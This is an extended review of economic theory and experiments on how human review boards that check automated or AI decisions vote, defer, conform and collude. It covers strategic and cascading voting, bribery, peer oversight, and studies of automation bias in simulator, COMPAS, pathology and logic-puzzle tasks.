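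If all three reasoned this way and always voted to overturn, their votes would carry no information, so that isn't an equilibrium either. In the symmetric equilibrium, reviewers who see no problem sometimes vote to overturn anyway. With these numbers, the agency can make sincere voting rational by letting a single vote overturn a refusal. Under that rule, 16.5% of cases are wrongly decided, compared with 19.9% under sincere majority voting.

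Unanimity creates a stronger incentive to vote insincerely. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, model a jury that can convict only if every juror agrees. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can reason that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, in which case they have probably seen something she missed. If every juror reasons this way, some vote to convict against their own evidence.

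The same logic applies to a board that must be unanimous to overturn a refusal. The table below assumes that half the refusals are wrong, that each reviewer judges 80% of cases correctly, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. In the strategic equilibrium, a reviewer who thinks the refusal is correct still votes to overturn it 29% of the time on a board of three and 56% of the time on a board of five.

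| Members | Rule and behaviour | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority, sincere | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 3 | Unanimity, sincere | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | Unanimity, strategic | 63.0% | 7.9% |
| 5 | Majority, sincere | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 5 | Unanimity, sincere | 32.8% | 0.03% |
| 5 | Unanimity, strategic | 62.8% | 11.1% |

With five strategic members, a unanimity rule does worse than majority rule on both kinds of error. It also overturns more correct refusals with five members than with three, which matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

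However, their jurors can't talk to one another before voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) changes the model and identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimous verdicts produce fewer errors than any other rule. Communication can also change how people vote. If two of three reviewers think a refusal is wrong and one thinks it is correct, all three learn from a preliminary show of hands that the refusal has an 80% probability of being wrong. They then all vote to overturn it, whichever rule the board uses.

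Discussion before a vote works only if members are willing to say honestly what they think, which is easiest when they want the same thing. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many people vote against their own information under a unanimity rule, as theory predicts, although the group decisions departed from the theory. Dishonest discussion is therefore probably a greater danger to a review board that meets before it votes than members calculating when their votes would be decisive.

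### Reputation and the united front

Members may not be fully honest in discussion because they want to look competent. *On committees of experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) studies experts who care about both the decision and how outsiders judge their ability. An earlier working paper with the same title (Visser and Swank, 2005) models a committee of two. Each member is either competent and always right, or incompetent and no better than a coin toss, and neither knows which he is. Outsiders see the committee's decision but never learn whether it was right.

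Suppose half of all experts are competent, and two competent experts always agree. If outsiders learn that two experts agreed, they raise their estimate of the chance that each is competent from 50% to 60%. If they learn that the two disagreed, they lower it to 33%. So once the decision has been made, both experts, including the one who lost the argument, want to hide any disagreement.

Visser and Swank illustrate this with the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets monetary policy in the United States. Its former vice-chairman Schultz said, "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." Only 8% of the votes on its policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents. This is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because a committee whose members really agreed would also have few dissents.

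Concern for reputation can change the experts' decision as well as how they present it. Suppose the two experts overturn an automated decision only if both think it is wrong. If it is overturned, outsiders know the experts agreed and put the probability that each is competent at 60%. If it stands, the experts may have disagreed, so the estimate is only 45%. This gives the experts a reason to overturn a decision when they disagree, even though the machine is then more likely to be right. They start to do so once being thought certainly competent, rather than certainly incompetent, is worth more to them than about 6.9 times the expected loss from overturning in such a case.

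This model predicts that reviewers will intervene too often, whereas people usually worry that human overseers defer too much. The prediction depends on outsiders never learning the right answer. If an agency tested reviewers on cases with known answers and published the results, they would gain more by being right than by appearing to agree.

The members who care most about their reputation have the strongest reason to misrepresent what they know. Visser and Swank compare them with the CIA officials who presented President Kennedy's advisers with an over-optimistic plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The historian Arthur Schlesinger attended the meetings and had doubts, but hesitated to raise them for fear of seeming presumptuous.

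Visser and Swank recommend requiring unanimity to depart from the status quo if members can't misrepresent the evidence, because that rule lets the member who cares least about his reputation decide. The best voting rule is less clear if members can misrepresent the evidence, since a rule that puts the right person in control may give the others more reason to mislead him.

Publishing the discussion may not help either. According to *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (2007), experts who must publish transcripts of their meetings will hold pre-meetings in private. An agency could collect each reviewer's written opinion before the board meets, but it would have to stop reviewers from conferring before they write.

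The order of voting matters too. Suppose reviewers vote aloud in turn, each judges 80% of cases correctly on her own, and half the refusals are wrong. If the first two both vote to overturn, a third who thinks the refusal is correct should conclude that she is probably mistaken and join them. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so they all copy the first two in what economists call a cascade.

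Letting members see earlier votes before casting their own does no harm on a board of three, because two votes already make a majority. On a board of five, it lowers the majority's accuracy slightly, from 94.2% to 92.7%, if members follow their own judgement whenever the earlier votes leave them in doubt. It weakens a unanimous vote more, as evidence that the decision is right. A 5–0 decision is right 99.9% of the time if the members vote separately, but 94.1% of the time after a cascade, because it then reflects only the first two members' judgements.

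Visser and Swank describe another reason for copying, which is that the second member wants to protect his reputation and so hides his disagreement with the first. This is much more harmful on a board of three, because the first speaker effectively decides alone. Having members write down their votes at the same time prevents both kinds of copying, but it doesn't remove the desire to present a united front.

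### Bribes and exchanged favours

Reputation can align votes without agreement between members, but members can also make deals with each other or with the people they supervise. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor may find evidence that would cost the worker money, and he can hide it but not invent it. The worker will therefore pay him to keep quiet. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much to report the evidence as the worker would pay him to hide it.

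A board makes bribery more expensive because a company must bribe a majority of its members. Suppose a software company will lose €60,000 if reviewers report a fault in its system, and each reviewer would ignore the fault for €40,000. The company would gain by bribing a lone reviewer, but bribing two members of a board of three would cost €80,000, more than it stands to lose. Laux made this argument for collective decisions.

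But a cleverer offer can defeat the argument. The company promises each member, for voting its way, €41,000 if her vote is pivotal and €100 if it isn't. A member who is reluctant only because she cares about the result will accept, since €41,000 is enough to compensate her if her vote is pivotal, and otherwise she gains €100 without changing the result. All three accept, so the vote is 3–0, no vote is pivotal, and the company pays €300. Ernesto Dal Bó analysed offers of this kind in *Bribing Voters* (2007). The offer fails if a reviewer would feel guilty, or risk her job, merely by casting the vote. It also fails if the ballot is secret, because the company can't check who voted its way, though secrecy makes it easier for members to escape blame.

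An agency can also conceal who sits on the board. *A Capture Theory of Committees* finds that keeping the members' names secret can make a committee harder to capture, and that revealing only its size is sometimes better still. For example, if an agency secretly draws three reviewers from a pool of twelve, a company that bribes six people has a 50% chance of having bribed at least two of the three, and would have to bribe eleven to be certain of it.

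*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 1999) proposes splitting the supervision of a firm between regulators who each learn only part of the information about it, so that each has less power to favour the firm. A board whose members all receive the same complete file lacks this protection. Splitting the file between members would provide it, but each would then judge the case with less evidence.

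Reviewers who check one another's work have something besides money to trade. Suppose two caseworkers review each other's decisions every week. Being reported for a mistake costs a caseworker 10 points, and reporting one earns 2. If both always keep quiet, neither gains or loses anything. If one reports the other, he gains 2 points this week, but his colleague retaliates, and from then on each loses 8 points a week. Let *d* be the chance each week that they will review each other again the following week. Keeping quiet is then the better choice if

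2 ≤ 8*d*/(1 − *d*),

which holds whenever *d* is at least 20%. The exchange of leniency needs no explicit agreement, only the expectation that the two will keep meeting.

The agency could rotate reviewers so that the same pair rarely meets again. It could also pay more for reports. At a reward of 6 points, silence lasts only if *d* is at least 60%, and above 10 points the two do better by reporting each other than by keeping quiet. Raising the reward is similar to Tirole's remedy and shares his assumption that nobody can invent evidence. If a caseworker can present a defensible decision as a mistake, a large reward will produce false alarms.

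Members of a board can trade votes in the same way. Laux's periodical mandates would limit how long such an exchange could last, but they would also give members less time to become good at the work.

### The dispute over redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that two offices doing the same job need not be wasteful, contrary to the common view. Engineers build reliable systems out of unreliable parts by duplicating them, and he thought governments could do the same. Two independent inspectors who each catch 90% of faults should catch 99% between them.

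This calculation counts only missed faults. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Larry Heimann (1993) distinguished the error of launching an unsafe space shuttle from the error of holding back a safe one. As with the voting rules compared earlier, adding an inspector who can stop a launch makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, so more redundancy doesn't automatically make the decision more reliable.

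Landau also assumes that inspectors work equally hard however many colleagues they have. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) questioned this for guards at nuclear sites. Guards may leave the work to each other, and each additional guard is another person who might help a thief. Managers who feel safer may also take greater risks. If two inspectors each relax until they catch 68% of faults instead of 90%, together they catch only 90%, the same as one inspector who hadn't relaxed.

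Michael Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, asked when a political leader should give the same task to several agencies that choose their own effort and have their own aims. Duplication can help if none of the agencies shares the leader's aims. It helps less if even one agency shares them, because the others can leave the work to that agency, and several agencies may then achieve less than one.

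Ting's result suggests that adding reviewers to a board is most useful when the agency has reason to distrust them. If the agency already has a conscientious reviewer, adding two more may lead her to do less. If the members of a three-person board make independent errors and their accuracy falls to about 71%, their majority vote is no better than a single reviewer who is right 80% of the time. The dispute is therefore largely about facts an agency can check, such as whether its reviewers read less carefully when they know others will read the same file.

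### Who could have prevented the harm

When a board lets something harmful through, there may be no single member who could have stopped it. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) formalize this problem for decisions that people or AI agents make in sequence. They call an agent counterfactually responsible for a harm if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A decision process has a responsibility gap if some path leads to a harm for which no agent is responsible in this sense. It has peer *k*-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents.

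In one of Mohsen and Naumov's examples, six factories discharge waste into three lakes, one factory after another. Each factory can choose between two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories choose it. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it can always prevent the harm, so it alone is responsible when fish die. If three agents instead control two factories each, one that discharges early and one that discharges late, then whenever fish die, two of the three agents could have prevented it.

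They also prove that if a process can have *k*-oversight, its decisions can be reassigned so that exactly *k* agents provide it, and they give an efficient method for finding the assignment. A process with (*k* + 1)-oversight also protects against *k* agents who collude, because at least one agent outside the group could still have prevented the harm.

Mohsen and Naumov mention a simultaneous majority vote in which three people decide to kill a cat. No voter could have saved it alone, so nobody is counterfactually responsible, although most people would blame all three. Mohsen and Naumov do not analyse votes taken in turn, but their definition can be applied to them. Suppose members A, B and C vote in that order on whether to permit a harmful act, and two votes in favour are enough. Four sequences of votes lead to harm.

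| A | B | C | Members who could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | Permit | None |
| Permit | Permit | Refuse | None |
| Permit | Refuse | Permit | C |
| Refuse | Permit | Permit | B and C |

In the first two rows, A could not have prevented the harm, because B and C could have outvoted him. After A voted to permit the act, B could not have prevented it alone, because C might have sided with A. Once B had also voted to permit it, C's vote no longer mattered. Majority rule therefore has a responsibility gap, even when the vote is unanimous.

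If each member instead has a veto, the act goes ahead only when all three permit it. Each could have refused, so all three are responsible and the board has 3-oversight. Two colluding members can no longer force the act through the way they could under majority rule.

The theorem about reassigning decisions also implies that the same sequence of majority votes can have 2-oversight if two people cast all three votes. One casts the first vote, and also the second if her first was a refusal. The other casts the rest. Either can then block the act, so this amounts to the familiar two-person rule.

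Responsibility in this sense depends only on what a member had the power to do. A reviewer with a veto is responsible even if the file misled her, and she may still neglect to read it because two colleagues could also refuse. *Consensus Building* studies a sponsor who needs a group's approval for a project, and finds that giving more members a veto can make approval easier to obtain, even when every member is initially reluctant.

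Vetoes also protect only against harmful actions, so the power to block a payment doesn't help a claimant who is wrongly refused housing support. To prevent that harm, each member would need the power to order the payment alone, and the board would then overturn many more correct refusals. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that future work could require more oversight for more serious harms. An agency that followed this suggestion might keep majority voting for ordinary appeals and give each member a veto over a few irreversible actions.

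## Experiments in which pairs and groups check a machine's recommendation

A second reviewer may catch errors that the first one misses, or may make the first one less careful, and theory doesn't settle which. Researchers have tested this by showing people machine recommendations that are sometimes wrong by design, and comparing people who work alone with people who work together. Groups did better than individuals in some of these experiments and no better in others. Much of the difference between these results seems to come from how the groups settled disagreements and how well their members could have judged the cases without the machine.

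### Two people watching the same instruments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes two experiments with a simple flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and named the right button. The experimenters warned participants that the aid sometimes erred but said that the map and gauges were always correct, so anyone who checked them could catch the aid's mistakes.

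In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the instruments, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84 for those without it. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

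The second experiment introduced pairs, with 48 of the 144 students flying alone and 96 flying with a partner. One student in each pair flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch for events and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) later reported this comparison in an aviation psychology journal.

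Two people watching independently should have done much better than one. If each misses 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 of the six. If either person can stop a wrong instruction, a pair should follow about 1.8 of the six instead of 3.25. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected gains that large, though it could have missed small ones.

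Skitka had thought a colleague might make people more alert, but also cited research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In one earlier experiment, people spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Sagan feared this effect among guards at nuclear sites. But we can't tell from the simulator experiment how much of the co-pilots' failure was due to loafing, because the multiplication problems also took their attention.

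Training reduced how often students followed the aid's wrong instructions, but none of it reduced how often they missed events when the aid gave no instruction. Students who learned that they could check the instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.31 for those who learned that they must check them and 2.59 for those whose training explained automation bias and the errors it causes. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference to either error. Training probably didn't help with missed events because students had no instruction to check. A housing reviewer with the same training might question the reason given for a refusal, but still overlook an odd payment date that the system hadn't flagged.

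A parallel NASA study tested professional pilots instead of students and also found automation bias in two-person crews. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Groups that talk until they agree

The simulator crews had no rule for settling a disagreement. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, required their groups to reach a consensus. They recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read short profiles, dating from 2013 and 2014, of criminal defendants from Florida and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction made by COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used to assess this risk.

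After practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six defendants alone, and 92 groups discussed six defendants in a chatroom until all members chose the same answer. The experimenters had planned groups of three, but dropouts left 43 groups with two members. COMPAS was correct for 56.7% of the profiles from which the experimenters drew the cases.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
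| Rejected it when it was wrong (catch rate) | 47% | 32% |
| Rejected it when it was right (false-alarm rate) | 37% | 24% |
| Decided correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Groups caught fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms. Because COMPAS was wrong almost as often as it was right, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and neither groups nor individuals did noticeably better than COMPAS would have done alone.

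With a more accurate machine, the groups' deference would have raised their overall accuracy. If the machine were right 90% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, groups would decide about 72% of cases correctly and individuals about 61%. Both would still be far less accurate than the machine, and groups would still catch fewer of its mistakes than individuals, although catching mistakes is the purpose of a review board.

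In the chat logs, COMPAS's prediction appeared as the first message, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members reposted it or cited it to support their own view. When members could not persuade each other, some groups adopted the algorithm's prediction. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." But a member with a firm objection could change a group's mind. In one case, a participant pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the other two quickly gave up the algorithm's prediction.

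Using COMPAS as a tiebreaker could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. Suppose group members judge independently and, like the people who worked alone, each reject 47% of wrong predictions and 37% of correct ones. A pair that follows COMPAS whenever it is split rejects a prediction only if both members want to, so it rejects just 22% of wrong predictions. A group of three that follows its majority rejects 46%. Across the experiment's 43 pairs and 49 groups of three, this averages to rejecting 35% of wrong predictions and 23% of correct ones, close to the actual 32% and 24%.

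On this account, discussion need not have made anyone trust the algorithm more. When a pair disagreed, there was no majority to overrule it. This is a rough calculation, which could be tested by comparing the pairs with the larger groups. If it is right, an agency should decide in advance what happens when reviewers disagree. A rule that keeps the machine's decision unless everyone objects settles every disagreement in the machine's favor.

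Chiang and colleagues also found differences between groups and individuals that don't show up in overall accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, but for groups the gap was only 1.8 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected a prediction. When a decision was correct, group members gave COMPAS more of the credit, and themselves less, than people who had worked alone, but they did not blame it more when a decision was wrong. These results only partly support Weber's worry that responsibility disappears in a group, and they come from participants who had little accountability for their decisions.

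Laux hoped that members with different backgrounds would cancel out each other's biases. In an earlier session, the experimenters had recorded how much each participant's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. The 13 groups whose members differed most in this respect followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they were no more accurate. With so few diverse groups, this is weak evidence about diversity in general, but it shows that a group can defer less without judging better.

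### Doctors who vote without talking

A group can check a machine's recommendation without discussing it. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, combined the separate judgements of 32 pathologists and trainees from ten American medical centres. The participants searched 48 images of brain tumours for dividing cells, which help doctors to grade a tumour, first unaided in early 2023 and again that summer with a neural network that marked suspected cells. Three participants hardly used the network, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

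The researchers then drew doctors at random and counted a cell as dividing if more than half of them had marked it. The doctors never met as a board and did not know that anyone would combine their answers with those of particular colleagues. Three other doctors used an antibody test to help establish which cells were really dividing. The table converts the study's average results into approximate numbers of cells.

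| | Dividing cells found (of 88) | Other cells marked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 74 | 3 |
| One doctor with AI | 72 | 15 |
| Majority of three doctors with AI | 74 | 8 |
| Majority of nine doctors with AI | 75 | 5 |

Voting removed many false marks but found hardly any additional dividing cells. The reduction in false marks was statistically significant with five or more doctors but not with three. Even nine doctors voting together made slightly more errors in total than the AI alone. They would need nearly three and a half hours between them to read the 48 images, compared with about 23 minutes for one doctor.

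Gu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether doctors relied on the AI when they should. If a doctor had judged a cell wrongly on her own and the AI was right, she switched to the right answer 77.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the majority of three doctors. If she had been right on her own and the AI was wrong, she kept her answer 73.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the majority.

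The last figure probably overstates the benefit of voting. If three doctors each independently keep to a right answer 73.5% of the time, their majority does so only 82.7% of the time. The reported figure is higher, probably because it counts only cells that most of the three had judged correctly without the AI, and these tend to be easier. Neither measure counts cells that both the doctors and the AI got wrong, so a weakness they shared would not show up. The doctors had also received reports on their mistakes after the first round. Although the researchers waited months and rotated or flipped the images, some doctors may have remembered what they learned, and the measures would count any resulting improvement as good use of the AI.

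Still, the table doesn't depend on these measures. Voting improved the results because the AI's false marks usually misled fewer than half of the doctors on any one cell, so the majority outvoted them. Condorcet's theorem predicts that a majority will do better than a single voter under these conditions.

### Separate votes, expertise or an easier task

The two studies differ in who took part and what they had to judge, as well as in whether participants voted separately or talked, so they may not show that reviewers should vote separately. Pathologists are trained to recognise dividing cells, and a test can confirm whether they are right, whereas nobody can tell from a short profile whether a defendant will reoffend. In a pilot study, people who judged the defendants without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

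Voting separately would have helped such reviewers little. If three of the people who judged defendants alone had voted independently, their majority would have caught 46% of COMPAS's errors, about the same as one person, and false alarms would have fallen from 37% to 31%. The discussion groups caught only 32% of the errors, so the voting rule matters, but separate voting would just have kept the board from doing worse than a single reviewer. The pathologists gained more because most of them usually recognised when a mark was false.

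Whether a majority can improve on its members therefore seems to depend on their expertise and the task, while the decision rule determines how much of their judgement the final decision reflects. Neither study isolates the effect of discussion, which would require randomly assigning the same experts either to discuss the cases or to vote on them separately.

Discussion might well help experts where voting can't. If eight of nine doctors overlook a dividing cell, a majority vote discards the ninth doctor's correct mark, but in a discussion she could point to the cell and explain what she saw. Losing such marks may be why the doctors found so few additional cells by voting.

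### A second opinion for a single reviewer

An agency that can't afford a board could instead show each reviewer a colleague's opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this with 428 online workers who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw the answers of an AI model, a modified version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, which got 15 reviews right and five wrong. Some also saw the opinion of another worker, who had judged the reviews earlier without the AI.

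With a second opinion, participants followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Misplaced trust fell by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, while misplaced distrust rose by 0.14 to 0.22. However, the rise in distrust affected three times as many reviews, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

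Participants seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself rather than to its quality. In one version of the experiment, the second opinions came from workers who agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. The AI was right on 75% of them, so the workers were right on at most 55% and may have been worse than chance. Yet their opinions reduced misplaced trust in the AI the most. In a second experiment, with 516 people, the effects were similar when the researchers described the second opinion as coming from another AI.

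A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once trusted the AI less when it was wrong, without rejecting it more often when it was right, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This is promising because reviewers could consult a colleague only on cases they find doubtful. Lu and colleagues tried to compare those who asked with similar participants who couldn't ask, but people who ask for advice may still differ from people who don't.

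It is also doubtful that participants read carefully. In the first experiment, the median participant finished in 176 seconds, which is under nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Most people must have skimmed the reviews and relied heavily on the advice. Some overworked caseworkers may do the same, but the experiment is weaker evidence about reviewers who read the whole file before looking at a colleague's opinion.

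### An artificial devil's advocate

Groups that agree too quickly sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view. Advocates who don't believe what they are arguing tend to be less persuasive, and they may worry that the group will reject them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model instead, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models of 2026.

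This experiment resembled a review board more closely than the COMPAS experiment did. Participants first predicted alone whether a defendant would reoffend. They then saw an AI prediction, discussed the case and each voted, with the majority deciding. The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups. Each group started with three members and judged eight defendants.

The researchers built a flaw into the AI by training it on data that included no Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The practice cases included no such defendants either, so participants had no warning of the flaw. An agency could easily face the same problem if it tested a system on ordinary claims and then used it on unusual ones.

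The devil's advocate came in four versions. It argued either against the AI's prediction or against the group's initial majority, and it either raised three objections at the start or took part throughout. In the interactive versions, the language model first checked whether each message analysed the case, then whether it supported the view under challenge. The advocate replied with a question or objection only to messages that did both.

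Only the interactive advocate that argued against the AI made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (*p* = 0.047), and a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if the advocate had no effect. The experiment tested four versions, so if the tests were independent, there was roughly a one in six chance of at least one such result by chance alone. The finding therefore needs repeating.

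Chiang and colleagues also found the improvement mainly for the kinds of defendants on which they had trained the AI, not for those where it was weakest and a review board would most need help. When they looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong, they did not find that the advocates had an effect. An advocate that objects to every prediction doesn't help a group tell which predictions are wrong, so the group still has to recognise the errors itself.

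Groups with the interactive advocate that argued against the AI made the most accurate decisions, but their members rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. An agency that judged such a tool by asking reviewers whether they liked working with it might therefore drop the version that helped most.

### Whether people or the machine should go first

In their 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues asked for individual predictions before showing the AI's answer, but they didn't do this in their experiment with COMPAS. The order could matter because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. A group might also do better to discuss a case before seeing the machine's answer, so that the answer can't steer the discussion.

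In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had 46 master's students solve 19 logic puzzles. Twenty-two students worked individually and 24 worked in six groups of four. All of them first answered each puzzle alone. The individuals then saw the AI's suggestion before giving a final answer. Some groups had a minute to agree on an answer before they saw the suggestion and could revise it. Others saw the suggestion first and then had two minutes for discussion.

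The AI was a simulated chatbot whose answers the researchers had written in advance. It answered 13 puzzles correctly, including the first nine, so that participants would trust it before it made its six mistakes. The study took place before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. A current model would probably solve more such puzzles, so a group would have fewer chances to learn that the model can be wrong.

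The AI's suggestions improved the results of both individuals and groups, especially the weaker ones. But talking to other people helped more than the AI did, and groups performed better than individuals who had the AI. Natali and colleagues also conclude that groups relied on the AI less than individuals did, the opposite of what happened with COMPAS.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, so one good member can correct the other three and the machine. Nobody can prove that a defendant will not reoffend. Housing claims raise both kinds of question. An employer's letter can settle when a wage was paid, but whether a claimant has a good excuse for a late form is a matter of judgement. The students also worked face to face and had already committed to an answer, and either of these could have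 made them more willing to challenge the AI.

The study is too small to settle which order is better. It split only six groups between the two orders, so one unusually able group could change the result, and only a very large difference would be convincing. Members of the "AI-first" groups had also already answered alone, so the study compares seeing the AI's recommendation before and after group discussion and doesn't test the effect of seeing it before forming any view.

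A further problem for a review board is that the machine has already decided each case before it arrives. The agency could hide the decision until each member had recorded a judgement. But if the board hears only appeals against refusals, its members will know that the machine refused every claim. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in claims that the machine had granted, which would give members more to read.

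### Strangers with a handful of cases

Most of these experiments used strangers who would probably never meet again. The people who discussed defendants knew each other only by cartoon avatars. Only the devil's advocate experiment had a group take a majority vote, while a computer combined the pathologists' votes after they had finished. No participant held a lasting mandate, so nobody had a reason to please someone who might reappoint them or to go easy on a colleague who would later review their work.

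A standing board might do better. If its members received feedback on hundreds of cases, they could learn where a system tends to fail, whereas participants in the COMPAS experiment had eight useful practice cases. But members might pay less attention if the system seldom erred. The machines that advised on defendants, film reviews and puzzles were wrong in between a quarter and almost half of the cases, which gave people frequent reminders to check.

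The stakes were also lower, since participants who judged defendants could earn 40 cents for each correct decision and no defendant's freedom depended on the answer. Higher stakes might make reviewers read more carefully, or make them more afraid to overrule a machine that their agency trusts. The machines in these experiments also could not respond to objections. A current AI system could answer a reviewer's questions at length, which might help her find its mistake or persuade her that there wasn't one.

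## Experiments on conformity and collusion between reviewers

If two people who check a machine both miss an error, they may have deferred to the machine or to each other. Economists and psychologists have studied how people influence each other's decisions in games without a machine, played mostly by students. In some of these games, two people who had to approve an action together did more harm than one person deciding alone, even though either could have blocked it.

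### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the two-person rule on bribery with 192 participants at the University of Munich. In the simplest version, one participant plays a firm and another an official. Each starts a round with 12 units, worth 5 cents each. The firm can send up to 12 units as a bribe, and the experimenters triple what it sends. If the official rejects the bribe, she keeps only the original amount and the rest benefits "the public", which is either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. If she accepts it, she keeps everything and decides whether to do the firm a favour, which costs her 4 units.

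| Official's choice | Firm has | Official has | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the bribe | 7 | 17 | +10 |
| Accepts it and does the favour | 23 | 23 | −24 |
| Accepts it and does nothing | 7 | 27 | −4 |

In a single round, an official who wants only money should take the bribe and do nothing in return. But the same people played ten rounds together, and a firm that gets nothing for its money has little reason to pay again, so an official who returns favours can keep receiving bribes.

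In other versions, two officials had to agree before the firm got its favour. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If one official still refused at the end, the deal failed.

With one official, 25% of possible deals went through. If two officials had each independently agreed that often, about 6% would have gone through. With two officials, 47% went through when each received the full tripled bribe and 42% when they split it. Both increases over the single official are statistically significant.

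Officials in the different versions did not differ significantly in how often they accepted bribes, so the gap came mainly from what they did afterwards. Pairs were better at keeping a profitable relationship going. Schikora's estimates suggest that pairs returned the favour less often than single officials for a bribe of 2 units (9% compared with 15%) but more often for a bribe of 8 (72% compared with 56%), which gave firms a reason to pay more.

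The veto did little to stop these deals. When one official initially wanted to do the favour and the other did not, the deal still went through 73% of the time if each received the full bribe, and 53% of the time if they split it. The officials' messages help explain why. Only about 12% of statements mentioned the harm to others, and in more than three quarters of those cases someone then argued for continuing the deal. One official wrote, "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)."

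If the officials' first, separate choices had been final, only 24% of deals would have gone through with full bribes and 22% with split ones. Both rates are about the same as for a single official and far above 6%. Officials in pairs favoured the deal in about 40% of their first choices, perhaps because they had already persuaded each other in earlier rounds, or because sharing the decision made it easier to justify.

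### When the two can talk

A student seminar paper by Horten (2018), *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compares Schikora's experiment with two others. In China and Germany, Frank and colleagues had groups of three play the firm and the official. The members could talk, and requiring them to agree did not reduce corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch instead placed the second person on the firm's side, so two people who could not talk had to agree before paying a bribe. As in Schikora's game, a successful bribe benefited the firm and the official but harmed others, though it also carried a small risk of exclusion from the experiment. Pairs paid less in bribes than single bribers when they played the game repeatedly, but not when they played it once.

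These experiments differ in more than communication, so Horten varied communication alone, with 177 participants at the University of Passau. A firm starting with €6 could offer €4 to two officials, who started with €2 each. If both accepted, the firm ended up with €12 and each official with €4. If either refused, everyone kept their starting amount. In half of the conditions, the officials could chat for 30 seconds before choosing.

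Chatting hardly changed how often an individual official accepted a bribe (50% of the time without it, 52% with it). But it raised the share of cases in which both officials accepted from 25% to 41%, and the share in which both refused from 25% to 38%. The officials' choices were almost independent without the chat and had a correlation of about 0.58 with it. By Kish's formula, that correlation makes two votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Under a rule that requires both officials to approve, more agreement lets more bad deals through even if nobody becomes more willing to take a bribe.

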